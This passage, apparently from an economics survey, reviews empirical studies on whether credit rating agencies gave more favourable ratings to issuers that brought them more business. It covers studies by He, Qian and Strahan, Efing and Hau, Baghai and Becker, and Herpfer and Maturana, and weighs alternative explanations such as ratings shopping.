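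A rough calculation supports this. In the $100 million deal with invented prices from the opening section, raising the AAA share from 80% to 82%, with the rest split equally between BBB and B, saves the issuer $49,000 a year. If investors then charge 12.5% more on the AAA tranche and 9.3% more on the others, the issuer's cost rises by about $77,000, more than it saved. But if the agency also overlooks riskier loans that pay just 0.1 percentage points more interest, the pool brings in another $100,000 a year. So if large issuers did benefit from favours, much of the benefit probably came from the loans they could include.

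However, an agency can also overrate bad loans because the issuer has fooled it. Faltin-Traeger and colleagues cite research suggesting that lenders used private information to choose which mortgages to turn into securities. A large lender that made its own loans may have known about problems that weren't in the files it gave the agency. Wary investors would demand higher yields on its tranches, and the tranches would later lose more, just as if the agency had knowingly inflated their ratings. None of the controls can separate these two explanations, because prices don't show what the agency knew or intended.

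### Liquidity, weak issuers and a changing market

Investors also ask for a higher yield on securities that are hard to resell. Large issuers' tranches had a median size of about $13 million in the boom, compared with $17 million for small issuers, and smaller tranches may have fewer buyers. He, Qian and Strahan control for tranche size but have no direct measure of trading. Issuer fixed effects account for any lasting difference in how easily an issuer's securities trade, but not for one that grew during the boom. For instance, if investors already held a lot of Countrywide's debt in 2006, they may have wanted a higher yield before buying more.

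The issuer's financial health is a more serious problem. Although the loans sit in a separate legal vehicle, investors may expect a strong issuer to support a troubled deal to protect its own reputation, and a weak issuer can't provide that support. Faltin-Traeger and colleagues studied more than 110,000 asset-backed securities and found that those from issuers with lower credit ratings were downgraded sooner. Many of the patterns they found were present well before the crisis.

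Large issuers had slightly worse credit ratings than small ones in the boom, and He and colleagues control for this. With fixed effects, they find that AAA spreads rise by about 7% when an issuer's own rating falls by a full letter, such as from AA to A. The premium for size remains after this control. But the control depends on the accuracy of issuer ratings, which come from the same agencies and gave little warning of the failures to come. If investors in 2006 thought that Countrywide or Lehman was weaker than its rating implied, they would have demanded higher spreads on its deals, and He and colleagues would have counted that as an effect of size. Fixed effects help with an issuer's lasting weakness but not with a decline during the period. Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same issuer, as Efing and Hau do, is one way to avoid this problem.

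Two other changes in the market could have affected large issuers more than small ones. In July 2004, regulators let banks move mortgage securities into off-balance-sheet companies without holding capital against them. Banks' tranches then paid spreads 10–15% higher than those of less regulated issuers. Deals also became more complex, with large issuers' deals averaging 18 tranches in the boom and small issuers' deals averaging 16. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) found in *Complexity in Structured Finance* that an increase in complexity of one standard deviation, a typical difference between deals, was associated with a 17% increase in defaults on AAA securities.

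He, Qian and Strahan control for both changes and still find an effect of issuer size. Their measure of complexity is crude, though, since it only counts tranches. HOT was also lowest at the start of the period and highest at the end, so it can reflect other changes over those years that mattered more for large issuers.

Large lead underwriters might also have won favours for the small issuers they served. He, Qian and Strahan ranked the lead underwriters as well as the issuers. They report that the effect on performance came mostly through large issuers, but they don't publish those results.

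Two accurate AAA ratings can also go with different spreads, because a rating describes how likely or how large a loss is, not when it happens. Investors want more interest on a bond that fails only in a severe recession, when they can least afford the loss, than on one that is equally likely to fail but could do so at any time. He, Qian and Strahan find that AAA tranches backed by loans from many states paid somewhat more, which fits this theory because such tranches fail only if the whole country is in trouble. But large issuers' pools were slightly less diversified across states, so this particular mechanism should have lowered their spreads.

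### Why higher yields didn't make the ratings accurate

Wary investors could protect themselves a little by asking for a higher yield, but the rating stayed the same, so anyone who relied on it alone had no warning. Banks' capital rules and funds' investment limits still treated a doubtful AAA tranche like a sound one. The higher yield may even have made the doubtful tranche more attractive to banks and funds, since it counted as equally safe.

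Investors seem to have priced only some of the extra risk of large issuers' tranches into the initial yields. In the sample with both initial yields and later price changes, large issuers' AAA tranches from 2006 fell about 9.5 points more than small issuers'. The difference is still about 6 points after He and colleagues take the initial yield into account. For tranches rated below AAA, the same adjustment reduces the difference only from 13 points to 11.

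The extra interest was also small compared with the later falls in price. A premium of 19 basis points a year over the average expected life of 5.6 years adds up to about 1% of the amount invested, while the AAA tranches of the largest issuers fell about 10 points more than those of small issuers. The premium could still have been fair if investors in 2006 saw roughly a one-in-ten chance of a crash on that scale.

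## Comparing agencies that rated the same issuer: the study by Efing and Hau

Large issuers may differ from small ones in many ways that affect their securities, and He, Qian and Strahan could control for only some of these differences. Efing and Hau instead ask whether an issuer got better ratings from the agencies to which it gave more work. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America gave S&P $157 billion of securities to rate, 76% more than the $89 billion it gave Fitch. If the bank's loans were unusually good or its finances unusually weak, that was true whichever agency rated its securities, so it can't easily explain why one agency would rate them more generously than the other.

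| Securities given to each agency to rate, 1999–2011 ($ billion) | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Scotland | 191 | 164 | 164 |
| Bank of America | 136 | 157 | 89 |
| Rabobank | 105 | 32 | 21 |
| Deutsche Bank | 25 | 67 | 22 |

Royal Bank of Scotland gave S&P and Fitch the same amount of work, so neither had more reason to please it. Rabobank gave Moody's four times as much work as Deutsche Bank did, but Deutsche Bank gave S&P twice as much as Rabobank did. Issuer share measures each bank's size across the whole market, so it doesn't reflect these differences. If agencies favour banks that give them more work, Moody's in particular should rate Rabobank's deals higher than they deserve, and S&P should do the same for Deutsche Bank's.

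### A mostly European sample

Efing and Hau started with 7,255 deals from Europe and North America, sold between 1999 and 2011 and worth almost $7 trillion. To judge whether a rating was generous, they needed to know how risky the deal was, but a database run by Moody's had enough detail for only 672 deals from 157 issuers. Of these deals, 620 were European and 52 were North American.

Each agency's view of a deal counts as one observation, so a deal rated by two agencies appears twice. This gives 1,404 deal-agency pairs, with 620 for Moody's, 433 for S&P and 351 for Fitch. About a quarter of the deals had ratings from only one agency.

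The main measure of loan quality is the fraction of loans at least 90 days behind on payments nine months after the sale, which averaged 1.3%. Analysts couldn't have seen these missed payments when they rated the deal, but Efing and Hau treat them as a sign of how good the loans were at the time. They also control for features that protect investors, such as cash reserves, guarantees and collateral worth more than the securities sold against it. He, Qian and Strahan had no comparable data on the loans.

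### Turning a deal's ratings into one number

A deal has several tranches with different letter grades, and letters can't be averaged. The step from BBB to junk (anything below BBB−) also matters much more to investors than the step from AAA to AA. Efing and Hau therefore estimate how much extra interest investors typically charged for each grade, using up to 10,625 floating-rate tranches sold at face value. They control for the tranche's size, expected life and currency, the type and country of the loans, and market conditions. Efing and Hau use the lower grade if two agencies disagreed about a tranche, and the middle grade if three agencies rated it.

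| Grade | Extra yield over AAA, in basis points |
|---|---|
| AA | 1 |
| A | 26 |
| BBB+ | 72 |
| BBB | 78 |
| Junk | 261 |

They then replace each grade an agency gave within a deal with that grade's typical spread and average the spreads, weighted by tranche size. They call this average the deal rating. A low number is good for the issuer, and a deal rated entirely AAA scores zero.

Take an invented $1 billion deal with tranches of $900 million, $60 million and $40 million. One agency rates them AAA, A and BBB. Its deal rating, in basis points, is

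0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 26.4 + 0.04 × 78.0 = 4.7.

Another agency gives the same tranches AAA, AA and BBB+, for a deal rating of

0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 71.8 = 2.9.

The second agency's rating is 38% better, although the difference is less than 2 basis points. Both agencies rate 90% of the deal AAA, so comparing AAA shares would show no difference.

An issuer can also enlarge the AAA tranche by putting more risk into the tranches below it. If the deal had $920 million of AAA debt, $40 million rated A and $40 million of junk, the AAA share would be higher, but the deal rating would be 11.5 basis points, more than twice as bad as the first agency's.

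The average deal rating in the sample is 10 basis points and the median is 4. The results don't depend much on the spreads used to convert letter grades into basis points. Efing and Hau find a similar pattern when they replace the spreads with the capital that American life insurers must hold against each grade, which ranges from 0.4% to 30%.

Tranches that an agency didn't rate are a bigger problem. Efing and Hau assign them a spread too, which is 44 basis points for an unrated tranche with no rated tranche above it. Suppose a deal has two equal AAA tranches that together make up 90% of its value, and Fitch rates only one of them. Fitch's deal rating would be about 20 basis points worse than if it had rated both AAA, and Fitch would also have less business with the issuer. If agencies often rated only part of a deal, this could create a link between business and good ratings even if no agency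 favoured any issuer.

### How much better the ratings were

Efing and Hau count shared business over the twelve months around a deal, from six months before its sale to six months after. The average is $10.2 billion, and the median is $3.6 billion. The main equation is

log(deal rating) = β × log(shared business) + controls.

Efing and Hau add a tiny constant to the deal rating so that they can take its logarithm when it is zero. They control for the deal's risk, loan type, country, date and number of tranches, and include issuer fixed effects. The estimate of β is −0.285, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings were better where an agency had more business with the issuer.

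Efing and Hau report that an increase of one standard deviation in shared business improves the deal rating by 41%, or about 4 basis points on an average deal. They get this by multiplying 0.285 by 1.44, the standard deviation of log shared business. That shortcut works well only for small changes. The exact calculation is

1 − e^(−0.285 × 1.44) = 0.34,

an improvement of 34%, or about 3.4 basis points.

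One standard deviation means giving the agency more than four times as much business. Bank of America's gap between S&P and Fitch was smaller, at 76%. On the same estimate, S&P's ratings of the bank's deals would be about 15% better than Fitch's, which is 1.5 basis points on an average deal.

The link is stronger when Efing and Hau use issuer fixed effects to compare each issuer with itself. Without them, β is −0.195. In the American data, by contrast, the effect of issuer size on AAA shares disappeared when issuer fixed effects were added. The size of the individual deal makes little difference after controlling for shared business.

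But comparing an issuer with itself over a 13-year sample also picks up changes over time in the business it shares with the agencies, which comparing one deal across agencies does not. Suppose a bank doubled its business with all three agencies between 2002 and 2006, while its deals became safer in ways that the controls miss. All three agencies would give it better ratings, and this would appear in the equation as evidence that agencies favour issuers who bring them more business, even though no agency had treated the bank better than its rivals did. The date controls wouldn't correct for this, because they remove only changes that affect every issuer.

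A separate control for each deal would solve this problem because it would leave only the differences between agencies that rated the same deal. It would also account for an issuer's finances weakening during the boom, which issuer fixed effects can't do. The main equation doesn't include such a control, so the estimate of −0.285 mixes differences between agencies with changes over time.

### Booms, complex deals and the three agencies

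Efing and Hau also test whether the link varied with market conditions, deal complexity and the agency. Their estimates imply the following improvements in the deal rating when an issuer's shared business doubles.

| | Improvement when shared business doubles |
|---|---|
| All deals | 18% |
| Issued 2004–2006 | 28% |
| Issued 2007–2008 | 16% |
| Issued in other years | 11% |
| Deal with 2 tranches | 5% |
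| Deal with 4 tranches | 14% |
| Deal with 10 tranches | 36% |
| Rated by Moody's | 16% |
| Rated by S&P | 20% |
| Rated by Fitch | 20% |

The link was more than twice as strong in the boom as in ordinary years, as the theory predicts. The estimate for 2007–2008 is not reliably different from the one for ordinary years.

The evidence for a link outside the boom is weaker than it looks in the published article. In the 2013 working paper, Efing and Hau used 726 European deals and measured business over the calendar year of the sale instead of the twelve months around the sale. They found a clear effect in 2004–2006, but none that they could distinguish from chance before or after. Only the boom result holds in both papers, which used different samples and methods.

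The finding on complexity also fits the theory, but part of it may have a simpler cause. A deal with a single AAA tranche scores zero with every agency, so its score can't show a favour. A deal with ten tranches usually has several below AAA, and an agency can be generous on each of them. Efing and Hau also tested complexity by comparing mortgage deals with deals backed by other assets, which they considered harder to rate. The link was stronger for the other assets in the working paper but stronger for mortgages in the published article. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

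All three agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. S&P and Fitch were stricter than Moody's with small clients, but their ratings rose more as a client's business grew. Taken literally, the estimates imply that S&P became more lenient than Moody's once an issuer gave it about $1 billion of securities a year to rate, and Fitch did so at about $3 billion.

DeAngelo's argument about auditors implies that a given amount of business should influence a smaller agency more. Fitch, the smallest of the three, fits this. S&P doesn't, because it appeared to respond more to its clients than Moody's did, even though it produced 40% of the ratings in the working paper's data, compared with 36% for Moody's. S&P may have had other reasons to respond more, and the US Justice Department later sued it over the influence of commercial concerns on its ratings. The gap between S&P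 and Moody's is also less certain than the gap between Fitch and Moody's, because only the Fitch gap appears in both versions of the study.

### More AAA debt from worse loans

Efing and Hau also compare simple averages across several thousand deals. On average, 33% of a deal rated by Moody's was not rated AAA, but the figure was 26% for the tenth of issuers that brought Moody's the most business and 25% for the top twentieth. S&P and Fitch were also more generous to their biggest clients.

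These comparisons understate the gap, because the average for all deals includes the large clients' deals, which were more than half of the total. The published figures are enough to calculate the averages for the remaining clients.

| | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of deal not rated AAA: top tenth of clients | 26% | 28% | 20% |
| Fraction of deal not rated AAA: other clients | 43% | 45% | 29% |
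| Loans at least 90 days late: top tenth of clients | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Loans at least 90 days late: other clients | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The largest clients had more AAA debt even though their borrowers were more often late on their payments and their deals were less likely to carry a guarantee. This counts against the explanation that big issuers simply had better loans.

The comparison is still rough. Efing and Hau have late-payment figures for at most about a fifth of these deals, and those deals may not be typical. Large and small clients may also have sold different kinds of debt. A pool of ordinary home loans can support a much larger AAA tranche than a pool of riskier assets, even if slightly more of the borrowers fall behind at first. Efing and Hau control for the type of loan in their main equation and still find that large clients did better.

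### Did business win good ratings, or did good ratings win business?

The most serious problem is that an issuer may give more work to an agency because its ratings are already favourable. Suppose Fitch honestly believes that Spanish business loans are safer than S&P thinks. A Spanish bank that sells securities backed by such loans will take more of its deals to Fitch. Fitch will then have more of the bank's business and give it better ratings, which is the pattern Efing and Hau find, even though no Fitch analyst has favoured the bank.

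Issuer fixed effects can't remove this problem, because the difference lies in how two agencies see the same bank. Efing and Hau also add a control for each agency, which barely changes the estimate. That control would account for an agency that was lenient to everyone, but not for one that was lenient about Spanish business loans.

Efing and Hau write in a footnote to the working paper that issuers who often use the same agency will have a good idea what ratings and favours to expect from it and may avoid the others.

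Companies that sell ordinary bonds seem to choose agencies like this. Kronlund (2010), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated whether each agency tended to rate a given company's bonds higher or lower than its rivals did. New bonds were more likely to have ratings from the agencies that already tended to rate the company higher, especially when the bond had only one rating. Companies also often delayed getting a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Mortgage issuers could switch agencies more easily than these companies could, so they probably had more scope to choose this way.

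However, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, tested three explanations of why corporate bonds have several ratings and found support only for the idea that companies buy an extra rating to satisfy regulations, not for rating shopping. If issuers of structured debt also chose agencies for regulatory reasons, some of the differences in shared business would be unrelated to leniency, which would make Efing and Hau's comparison more trustworthy.

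But structured debt shows signs of ratings shopping too. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that agencies were more likely to have downgraded a CDO tranche by January 2008 if it had only one rating. In their working paper, Efing and Hau found that deals rated by a single agency had worse ratings than other deals in normal times but better ones in 2004–2006. They took this as a sign that issuers hid unfavorable ratings during the boom. Shared business also had its largest effect on ratings in those years, so some of that effect may come from issuers seeking out lenient agencies rather than from agencies favoring large clients.

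But shopping doesn't always produce the pattern that Efing and Hau found. Suppose an issuer sells ten deals and hires S&P for all of them. Fitch is as generous as S&P on five deals and stricter on the other five, so the issuer publishes Fitch's ratings only on the first five. S&P then gets twice as much business as Fitch, but Fitch's published ratings are just as generous because its stricter ones go unpublished. Shopping can explain the pattern only if the issuer keeps publishing some ratings from the stricter agency. It might do so because investors want two ratings, and three-quarters of the deals in the sample had ratings from more than one agency.

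### What the timing of the business can settle

Efing and Hau's main measure can't settle the question by showing whether the business or the good ratings came first, because half of its twelve-month window falls after the deal. They report similar results when they extend the window to a year on each side, and when they count only business in the six or twelve months after the deal.

These checks make it less likely that the result is due to the choice of one window. But every window includes business that came after the rating, which is where an issuer's reward for a good rating would appear. If a bank gets a generous rating in March and brings the agency five more deals by December, the agency may have been generous to win those deals. It is equally possible that the agency held an honest but optimistic view and the bank came back because it liked the rating.

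A window that ended before the deal would be more informative, because later deals could not explain a link between past business and good ratings. Even then, Fitch's favourable view of Spanish business loans might have attracted the bank years ago and might still shape Fitch's ratings.

The best evidence would come from a change in business unrelated to any agency's opinion of the loans. Suppose a bank that has always used Moody's merges with one that has always used Fitch. Both agencies now have a larger client, but the loans in each bank's pools are the same. If Moody's then became more generous on the first bank's usual kind of deal, with no similar change for other issuers, the issuer's choice of agency would be unlikely to explain it.

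Even if issuers' choices explain the whole pattern, lenient agencies still win more work. Small issuers can reward leniency just as large ones can, so limiting the size of any one client would do little to fix this.

### A small effect on the deal, a larger one on its lower tranches

An improvement of 3.4 basis points would save the issuer about $700,000 a year on the average deal of $2.08 billion, assuming investors charged the usual price for each grade. The saving would be nearer $170,000 a year for a deal of median size with a median rating. Both figures assume that the issuer quadruples its business with the agency.

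Averaging over the whole deal understates the favour, because most of the deal is AAA debt that adds nothing to the score, so the entire improvement has to come from the thin slices below it. To gain 3.4 basis points, an issuer would need about 4% of the deal to be rated AAA instead of BBB.

Efing and Hau also run their equation on the fraction of the deal below AAA. Their estimate implies that the same fourfold increase in business cuts this fraction by about 25%, which would reduce the median cushion from 8% of the deal to about 6%. AAA investors would then lose money if the pool lost 7% of its value, a loss the 8% cushion would have absorbed. He, Qian and Strahan estimated a similar cut, from 11% to 9%, for an issuer with 10% of the American market.

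Agencies may also have done larger favours for deals backed by the worst loans. In the working paper, Efing and Hau found that the link between business and ratings was about twice as strong for deals near the bottom of the quality range as for the rest. They left issuer fixed effects out of that test to save computing time, so the result could reflect unmeasured differences between large and small issuers.

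In the working paper, Efing and Hau also found no sign that investors charged more on equally rated tranches from issuers that sold a lot of structured debt, even in 2004–2006. This conflicts with the American evidence from He, Qian and Strahan, who found that large issuers paid a premium in the boom. Investors in Europe may have been less suspicious than those who bought American mortgage securities, in which case issuers there kept the full benefit of a generous rating. But the results could differ even if investors everywhere thought alike, because Efing and Hau measured an issuer's size by the total value of its deals on two continents, while He, Qian and Strahan used its share of a single market.

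Europe's issuers were also different. The largest clients of the three agencies in Efing and Hau's data include Santander, Lloyds and Barclays, big banks that also have their own bonds rated. Shared business leaves out the fees for rating those bonds, so it may understate how much such a client mattered to an agency.

The main sample includes only 52 North American deals, so it provides little evidence about the market where the mortgage crisis began. Efing and Hau therefore repeat the test on 4,337 deals from both continents, excluding those of the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and get a β of −0.234, close to the main estimate. However, about 80% of the observations in this larger sample lack some of the data on risk, so the test does less to rule out the possibility that large clients had safer deals.

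## Fee records, bank ratings and corporate bonds

Efing and Hau had to count rated securities because agencies rarely publish what each client pays them. Since May 2010, however, India's markets regulator has required agencies to disclose which rated companies also buy other services from them, such as risk management advice or industry research, and what share of each company's payments goes to those services. Baghai and Becker (2018) used these records in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* to test whether an agency gives better ratings to companies that also pay it for other work.

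The sample covers 7,083 companies and five agencies from 2010 to 2015. S&P, Moody's and Fitch, or their parent companies, own at least half of three of these agencies. Each agency's rating of a company in a given year counts as one observation, which gives 26,760 in total. The company bought other services from the agency in only about 4% of these observations.

### Better ratings from the paid agency

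Companies that bought other services had ratings about three notches better than other companies in the same industry. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A− to A. Most of this gap probably exists because safe companies buy more of these services, not because agencies favoured their customers. About 31% of AAA issuers bought them, compared with less than 1% of issuers rated below BBB−.

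Baghai and Becker therefore compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. Suppose the agency CRISIL sells advice to a company and rates it A, one notch above the A− from its rival ICRA, which sells the company nothing. On average, the agency that sold advice rated the company 0.3 notches higher. This comparison removes anything about the company that affects all its ratings, including year-to-year changes in its finances, which Efing and Hau's main equation couldn't remove. Baghai and Becker also account for an agency being more lenient than its rivals to all companies in a given year.

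Few companies qualify for the comparison, because a company must have ratings from at least two agencies and buy other services from some of those agencies but not all. At most 562 observations of paying clients meet the first condition, and these companies may care more about their ratings than most companies do.

Ratings also rose with the amount paid, which Baghai and Becker could calculate for about three-quarters of the paying observations. They write that doubling the payment goes with an improvement of about 0.4 notches, but this overstates their own estimate. Their equation uses the logarithm of one plus the payment in millions of rupees, with a coefficient of about 0.4. For the median paying client, which spent 0.52 million rupees, doubling the payment implies an improvement of

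0.404 × (ln 2.04 − ln 1.52) = 0.12 notches.

Even a very large client would gain only 0.28 notches. By the same equation, the median client would need to spend about 17 million rupees, or $250,000, to gain a full notch. Baghai and Becker put the amount at 2.6 million rupees, or $38,000. They stress that they have no evidence that anyone has paid for a better rating this way.

The gap was much larger, at about one notch, for companies that another agency had rated just below AA− or BBB−, where a slightly higher rating gives access to more investors. This is consistent with favouritism, but it could also result from how Baghai and Becker chose these companies. They selected cases in which an unpaid agency had given a fairly low rating, so any other agency's rating would tend to be higher.

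### Were the better ratings deserved?

Baghai and Becker find that companies advised by the agency that rates them default more often than others with the same grade. If the agency rated these companies better because it had learned something good about them that its rivals didn't know, the ratings would be accurate, and the companies should default no more often than the others.

| | Average default rate in the following year | Difference for companies that bought other services |
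|---|---|---|
| All companies | 3.8% | about 1 point higher |
| Rated BBB− or better | 1.3% | about 0.7 points higher |
| Rated below BBB− | 8.3% | about 12 points higher |

Defaults are rare, so this result rests on few cases. The default sample has about 1,000 observations of paying clients, so a difference of 1 percentage point is roughly ten extra defaults. Nearly half of the extra defaults come from fewer than 50 observations of companies rated below BBB−. The test also has to compare different companies, since a company either defaults or doesn't, whichever agency rated it. In the strictest version of the test, paying clients still default more often, but the link with the amount they paid is no longer distinguishable from chance.

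### Why payments are better evidence than volumes

Efing and Hau's measure of shared business counts the deals on which the issuer bought the agency's rating, so good ratings can raise it almost automatically. Buying risk advice is a separate decision from buying a rating, and a company can get the two from different agencies. Measuring payments also avoids the problem of unknown discounts.

The timing of the payments is also slight evidence that they are not just rewards for good ratings. When Baghai and Becker include both this year's payment and last year's, last year's is more clearly linked to the current rating. Rewards paid after a good rating could not produce this pattern by themselves.

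But a company may still prefer to do business with the agency that thinks best of it. Suppose CRISIL honestly overestimates some companies for several years. They are pleased and hire CRISIL as an adviser, and later they default more often than their ratings imply. The records would then show payments, better ratings and more defaults, even though the payments had not affected the ratings. Baghai and Becker also raise the possibility that companies use the advisory work to learn how to fool the agency's models. With their data, they can't distinguish this from the agency doing its clients a favour.

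The payments also don't measure everything a client is worth to an agency, because they leave out the fees for the ratings themselves. The median payment for other services was only about $7,600. An agency would be unlikely to risk its reputation for that sum, so the payment may indicate a closer relationship that also brings in other income. Baghai and Becker report similar results when they measure payments as a percentage of the agency's revenue, but this percentage is only part of the client's share of revenue, which would also include rating fees.

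Disclosure may have reduced favours before the data begin, so the effect of secret payments could be larger than 0.3 notches. Baghai and Becker note that Butler and Cornaggia (2012) found no clear link between fees and ratings in a small sample of US bonds whose prospectuses reported the fees. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

### Did securitisation business help banks' own ratings?

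A bank that sells mortgage securities also needs a rating for itself, because that rating affects what it pays to borrow. An agency that wanted to keep the bank's securitisation work could give the bank itself a more generous rating. *Bank ratings* (Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez, 2013) tested for this using 38,753 quarterly ratings of banks by the three big agencies between 1990 and 2011.

They rank the banks by rating and then rank them again by their estimated risk of default two years later. The risk estimates come from Moody's KMV, a service that calculates them partly from share prices. If a bank is 20th safest out of 100 by its rating but 35th by its later risk, the agency has placed it 15 positions too high. Comparing ranks doesn't penalize an agency for failing to predict a crisis that makes every bank riskier, as long as the agency puts the banks in the right order.

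Large banks were rated too highly. An increase in size of two standard deviations was associated with a position 15 places too high in a ranking of 100, roughly the difference between A− and A. Hau and colleagues estimate that such an improvement lowers a bank's borrowing cost by about 40 basis points, or $4 million a year on $1 billion of debt. If a bank could get the higher rating in return for its securitisation business, it would save much more than Efing and Hau's estimates imply for a typical deal.

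However, the effect of size has an innocent explanation. Governments tend to rescue large banks, and a rescue often protects the bank's lenders while its shareholders lose heavily. An agency that expects a rescue can honestly give a large bank a better rating than its share price would suggest.

The comparison between agencies is more informative, because a rescue would protect lenders whichever agency had rated the bank. Hau and colleagues find that banks got better ratings from an agency when they gave it a lot of securitisation business. This extends Efing and Hau's result from ratings of a bank's deals to ratings of the bank itself.

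It also has some of the same weakness, since a bank may bring more deals to an agency that already thinks highly of it. Rating shopping seems a less likely explanation, since banks rated by several agencies tended to have less favourable ratings relative to their later risk.

### Corporate bonds: mixed results

Ordinary companies can benefit from a late downgrade as well as from a generous first rating, because their bonds stay on the market for years. A late downgrade can show up in bond prices. Suppose bad news will eventually take $10 off the price of a bond. If the agency acts quickly, the price might fall $4 before the downgrade and $6 after it. If the agency holds back to please the company, investors will notice the trouble themselves, and the price might fall $9 before the downgrade and only $1 after it.

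Covitz and Harrison (2003) examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*. If agencies protect important clients by delaying their downgrades, investors should anticipate those downgrades more than other companies'. If agencies mainly protect their reputations, they should avoid such delays. Covitz and Harrison conclude that conflicts of interest had no important influence on rating changes and that reputation was the main motive.

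This is the clearest evidence against large clients getting special treatment, but the method can't detect every favour. It uses only rating changes, so it misses companies that were spared a downgrade, including any that were rated too high from the start and stayed there. The study dates from 2003, so it doesn't cover how agencies behaved in the boom that followed.

An episode at Moody's suggests the opposite. In April 1982, Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones, so that an A bond became A1, A2 or A3, and it had to sort its existing clients all at once. Cheong, a researcher at Singapore Management University, found in the thesis *Credit Rating Agencies and Conflict of Interest* that bonds were more likely to land in the upper part of their old grade if the issuer had sold more or larger bonds in the previous five years.

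This pattern could mean that Moody's favours companies that borrow often, because it earns more from them, or that these companies are safer than others in the same broad grade. It would show favouritism only if their bonds later did worse than others with the same new grade.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been an agency's clients for longer tended to have better ratings. Here too, the agency may become attached to an old client, or it may know the company well enough to see that it is safer than its accounts suggest. The length of a relationship is also a poor measure of a client's importance, since a company can stay with an agency for thirty years and sell very few bonds.

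### Do many small clients explain the weaker results?

Frenkel's theory predicts fewer favours in corporate bonds, where many companies each borrow only occasionally. Each company also brings an agency little revenue. One that pays $100,000 for one bond rating a year would have supplied about 0.004% of the $2.4 billion that Moody's earned from ratings in 2014. Under the simple condition in the theory section, with a 50% chance of the client leaving and a 60% loss of business after exposure, the agency should do this company a favour only if the chance of exposure is below about 1 in 30,000. For an average top-ten mortgage issuer, which supplies 2.6% of revenue, the threshold is about 1 in 46.

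But the agency wouldn't lose 60% of its business if a small favour were exposed. Few investors would abandon Moody's because it had kept one company's rating a notch too high for six months. The agency could therefore be slightly generous to many small clients without risking much. The Indian results fit this pattern, with thousands of companies, small payments and an average gap of only a third of a notch. Having many clients may do more to limit the size of favours than to prevent them.

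Market power is another possible reason for stricter corporate ratings. In *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019) examined S&P's ratings of companies in 27 developed markets. After adjusting for the companies' finances and other conditions, they found that ratings fell by 2.6 notches in the United States and 4.3 notches elsewhere between 1994 and 2016. Ratings became tougher after the global agencies gained market share. After the American regulator officially recognized a Japanese rival in 2007, the global agencies lost market share in Japan and became more lenient there.

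This fits the idea that an agency with few competitors has less to fear from an unhappy client. But Hung and colleagues measure how strict agencies were with companies in general. If S&P became two notches stricter with everyone but still rated its largest clients half a notch higher than comparable companies, their method would detect only the increased strictness.

Similarly, comparisons between kinds of debt don't show whether a company that brought an agency a hundred times as much business as another got a better rating. *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* (Goff, 2011) reported on a study which found that agencies rated countries and cities more harshly than banks and companies, which paid about twice as much. Over thirty years, 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, while no A-rated country did. So an A rating meant different things in different markets, perhaps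 because some markets were more profitable.

### European securities after the reforms

US and European regulators tightened the rules for rating agencies after 2008. The European Union introduced controls on conflicts of interest in 2009 and later required at least two ratings for structured debt. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behaviour* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2024) compares yields on European asset-backed securities before and after these changes, using 12,469 tranches issued between 1998 and 2018.

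They use "catering" to mean that an agency matches a rival's rating to please the issuer, and they look for it in tranches that the agencies rated identically. Before the crisis, investors demanded a higher yield on these tranches, as if they suspected catering. That extra yield disappeared after the crisis. Signs of rating shopping remained, because investors still treated the number of ratings as a warning. According to Karimov and colleagues, Owlett and Yu (2016) found much the same in 622 American CDO tranches sold between 2009 and 2013.

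This does not show that favours to large clients have ended, because the test does not measure how much business an issuer brings. Agencies can also agree honestly, and investors may stop asking for extra yield because they have become more trusting, whether or not the agencies have changed. Karimov and colleagues find that buyers of AAA tranches may still rely too much on the rating.

### Loans whose interest depends on the rating

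American corporate loans show more directly what agencies did after the crisis. Some loans become more expensive when an agency downgrades the borrower. In 2005, for example, Walt Disney arranged a $2.25 billion loan at 13 basis points above a benchmark if its rating was A+ or A, and 14 if it was A−. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, while one from A to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year.

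Herpfer and Maturana's *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* tests whether agencies avoid downgrades that are expensive for the client. It follows 1,988 loans made to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.6% chance of a downgrade. That chance was 0.67 percentage points lower when the next downgrade would raise the loan's interest rate by about 12 basis points more than usual.

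Safer companies may choose loans with steeper penalties, so Herpfer and Maturana also follow each loan over time. As a borrower's rating moves, the next downgrade may raise its interest rate sharply or not at all under the same contract. Measured this way, the effect is larger, at 1.4 points. They find no such link for loans whose interest depends on accounting ratios, where a downgrade doesn't change the rate.

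A company might also escape a downgrade by hiding bad news from the agency. Herpfer and Maturana test this using the fall in commodity prices in 2014 and 2015, when oil and mining companies were visibly in trouble. Among these companies too, downgrades went mainly to borrowers that would lose little from them, but this evidence is thin because there were only 16 such downgrades.

The main measure is what a downgrade costs the borrower, which can be high even for a small client, so it doesn't show whether the client's importance to the agency matters. Herpfer and Maturana therefore use two signs that a borrower was likely to be profitable for the agencies, and ask whether the agencies were more reluctant to downgrade such borrowers.

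The agencies held back more for companies that had borrowed more through loans in the previous four years. When Herpfer and Maturana follow individual loans over time, the difference is no longer statistically significant, though its size is similar. Loan volume is also only a rough guide to what a company pays an agency.

The other sign is a rating below BBB−, because agencies earn more from rating such companies. In 2020 these companies accounted for 19% of Moody's corporate ratings but 36% of the revenue, or about 2.4 times as much per rating as safer companies. The agencies were more reluctant to impose expensive downgrades on these borrowers, and the result holds when Herpfer and Maturana follow individual loans. But only about 7% of the loans went to companies rated this low, and those companies differ from safer ones in many other ways.

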